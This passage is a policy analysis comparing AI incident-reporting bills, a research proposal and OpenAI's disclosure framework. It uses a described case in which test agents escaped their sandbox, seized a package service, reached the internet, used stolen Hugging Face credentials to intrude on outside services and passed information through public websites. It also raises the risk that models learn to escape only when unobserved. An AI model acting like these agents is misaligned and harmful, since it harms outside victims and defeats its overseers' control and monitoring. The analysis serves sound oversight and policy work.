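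An exception applies when the behaviour arises solely because an evaluation was designed to elicit it, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in production. The July attack should fall outside this exception for the same reason it fell outside California's.

If the bill had been in force and had covered OpenAI's models, the first report would have been due before the attack. Responders saw on 27 June that agents were using the package service as a route to other systems. The seven-day deadline would have fallen on 4 July, a week before the agents reached Hugging Face's production servers. This assumes that what the responders knew counted as the company's knowledge, which the bill does not settle.

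The bill also covers near misses, but only if they posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and only if luck or someone outside the company prevented the harm. The GitHub maintainer who refused Mythos 5's malicious code was outside the company, but whether the risk was serious enough is debatable. Another part of the bill covers dangerous capabilities, so a developer could have to report that a model is very good at hacking even if the model has never misbehaved.

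The bill defines which incidents must be reported in more detail than what a report must contain. A report must include a description of the incident, when the developer discovered it, any known causes, such as a failed safeguard, and any implications for security or safety. The list omits the victim, the agent's instructions, earlier warnings and the conditions for restarting, though the Secretary could add them. The bill also does not require the developer to warn the victim.

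A larger bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed two days after OpenAI's announcement. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte with the Democrat Lori Trahan and four others. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, the bill would require a report within 72 hours of a critical safety incident. One trigger is losing control of a model, even if no harm results. The commentary reads this as covering any escape from a test sandbox, but it also urges Congress to say so in the definition, which suggests that the current wording is unclear. The act would replace the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois. Its reports would be about as short as those the state laws require, and optional regulations could add further contents.

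Two other House bills cover reporting more briefly. The AI Kill Switch Act, by Moran and the Democrat Ted Lieu, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down dangerous models and would require companies to report incidents, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary programme at NIST with a national database of AI flaws and failures.

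### From reports to investigations and repairs

The Canary commentary criticizes the FRONTIER Act for requiring reports without giving officials the power to demand documents. It contrasts this with US aviation, which has a confidential reporting office and a separate board that investigates crashes and can issue subpoenas. Moran's bill allows subpoenas, but mainly to check whether a developer has complied with the reporting duty. It is less clear that officials could use them to find out why an agent escaped.

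An investigating body also needs a firm legal basis. The commentary cites the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022 without a statute or subpoena power. The board usefully investigated an intrusion at Microsoft, but the government dissolved it in January 2025 during another investigation.

Ortega (2025) proposes an incident regime for tracking and countering threats to national security, which goes further than either bill. Developers would write a structured argument that a system is safe before releasing it, and would report any event that weakens a claim in that argument within 24 hours. A government agency could then investigate and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. This trigger is attractive for sandbox escapes because, if a developer has claimed that its sandbox will hold, an escape plainly weakens the claim, and nobody has to measure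 harm or prove deception. But a developer that claims little would have little to report, so someone else would have to check the argument.

Ortega bases his proposal on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous biological agents. He limits it to publicly released systems but notes that developers could write similar arguments for internal use. His comparison with biology is a reason to include internal use from the start, since a laboratory leak also happens before anyone releases a product.

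### OpenAI's disclosure standard

OpenAI published its own reporting standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September. It had promised one eleven days earlier, when it acknowledged the wiki incident, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* disputed OpenAI's claim that no clear standard existed, because the company had already signed the EU's code of practice. That objection is only partly right, because reports under the code go to regulators and concern serious incidents, and the wiki incident probably wasn't serious enough to qualify.

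Under the framework, any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those that may require notifying a third party, have no fixed timetable. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on this third track.

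Sorting cases by complexity makes sense for a research publication but not for a warning. Intrusions into other companies are usually complex, so the cases that most need prompt notice have no deadline. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack within a day of discovering its role, much faster than its later framework would have required.

A published report will cover what happened, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The company released six such reports with the framework. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* dates the earliest case to October 2025. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, another case, from April 2026, involved agents working on a shared workbook. They were supposed to use only local files,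 but one put the files on the public internet and sent the others a link. The harm was slight, but this was a sign, weeks before the agents began posting on the wiki, that they would use public websites to pass information to one another. Under a six-day target, other developers might have heard about it in spring.

OpenAI says the six reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs. The company currently decides what is worth publishing, but it plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators, and to propose ways of reporting incidents to the US government.

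| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act | Ortega's proposal | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers an escape that does no harm | Yes | Probably, as loss of control | Yes, if the model is public and the escape weakens a safety claim | If OpenAI chooses to publish it |
| First report | 7 days, or sooner if the danger is imminent or continuing | 72 hours | 24 hours | 6 or 12 business days, or no deadline |
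| Recipient | Secretary of Commerce | Commerce Department | A government agency | The public |
| Status | In committee when last recorded | In committee when last recorded | Research paper | Voluntary, in use |

### Objections and replies

Companies worry that a candid report will be used against them in court. Moran's bill would bar reports, and material created solely to prepare them, from being used in lawsuits and prosecutions against the developer. Governments could not use them to regulate the developer or punish it for the incident, though they could still act to prevent harm and enforce the reporting duty. The Canary commentary draws a comparison with aviation, where people who promptly volunteer reports of near misses almost always escape discipline.

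Moran's bill gives broad protection to incident reports, but not to the incidents themselves. Hugging Face could still sue using its own logs, and could seek OpenAI's transcripts, because they existed before any report. This is little help to a victim that never learns of the intrusion, and the reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws. A safe harbour should therefore apply only if the developer has warned the victim. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot also seems wise, because nobody knows how much more companies would disclose in return for this protection.

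A reporting duty could also discourage rigorous testing, since companies that test their models harder will find more to report. To counter this, Arnold and Llerena propose a minimum standard for risk assessments, which current laws lack. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports. Minimum requirements should also cover what happens after a test, because Anthropic had the evidence of its January incident for months before anyone noticed it.

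The Canary commentary warns that developers under pressure to reduce escapes might train models that no longer try to escape, or models that try only when nobody is watching. Either outcome would produce fewer reports, so regulators should not treat a decline as proof of safety unless an independent reviewer has examined the logs.

Periodic reports for less urgent events would keep agencies from being flooded, but Arnold and Llerena think even an event like the Hugging Face breach may allow a relaxed timetable. That is reasonable for the full analysis but not for the first warning. When OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, other copies were still running in its network, and account owners on other services did not know that agents had used their accounts. Arnold and Llerena's other option, a brief notice first, suits this case better. Any intrusion into someone else's system could require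 a notice within a day, while attempts the sandbox stopped could go into a quarterly list.

Detailed reports might also help attackers. Moran's bill would require the Commerce Department to create procedures to protect sensitive information, although ten congressional leaders would learn of any report about a continuing danger within 48 hours. Arnold and Llerena want clear confidentiality rules too, but they would let governments warn vulnerable companies. They note that the EU's AI Act allows the exchange of confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. A developer could write a confidential report that identifies the software flaw and explains how the agents used it, and a public version that leaves out the method and is released only after the flaw is fixed.

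### A first notice and a full report for the Hugging Face case

A first notice can be very short. The following example is invented but uses only what OpenAI knew on 20 July, the day it found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files.

> OpenAI was running the AI agents that probably entered your systems this month. We were testing their hacking skill with some safeguards turned down, and they had no permission to contact outside services. Today we found the Hugging Face credentials listed below among files they had stored elsewhere. We are stopping the test runs but cannot yet confirm that all activity has ended. We do not know how many agents took part, what they copied or why. Please replace these credentials and keep all your logs. We will send the times of the agents' connections as we find them, and will update you tomorrow.

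The copy for a regulator would add the models' names, the state of the sandbox and any earlier warnings. The full report would supply any missing information. The table shows what OpenAI knew, or could have found in its own records, on three dates.

| Question | 5 July | 20 July | 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which safeguards were off, and what were the instructions? | In the test records | In the test records | Published |
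| Which barrier failed? | Agents had taken over the package service | Agents had also reached the internet through unknown flaws | Full sequence known |
| Who was affected? | OpenAI, and Hugging Face users whose tokens agents had used in May, if anyone had searched the transcripts | Hugging Face, and perhaps others | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and users of other services |
| Had it stopped? | Apparently, once staff had replaced the service | Uncertain | Yes, after a last shutdown on 29 July |
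| Were there earlier warnings? | The May message board and the alert of 27 June | Also the outage of 4 July | Published |
| How many agents attacked? | No outside attack yet | Unknown | About 700 |
| Why did they do it? | Unknown | Unknown | Mainly to learn how a scorer worked, according to METR |
| What must change before testing restarts? | OpenAI planned to use a rebuilt package service | Not yet decided | New controls, and who has checked them |

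On 20 July, OpenAI could have answered the question about earlier warnings only by asking people outside the response team, whose leaders had not heard about the message board. A form that included the question would have given those leaders a reason to ask. OpenAI could not have reported the number of agents or their motive before METR's work on the transcripts.

The question about restarting would have been most useful in early July. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the open internet the next day. Anyone completing a report before then would have had to explain why agents that had taken over the old package service could not also take over its replacement.
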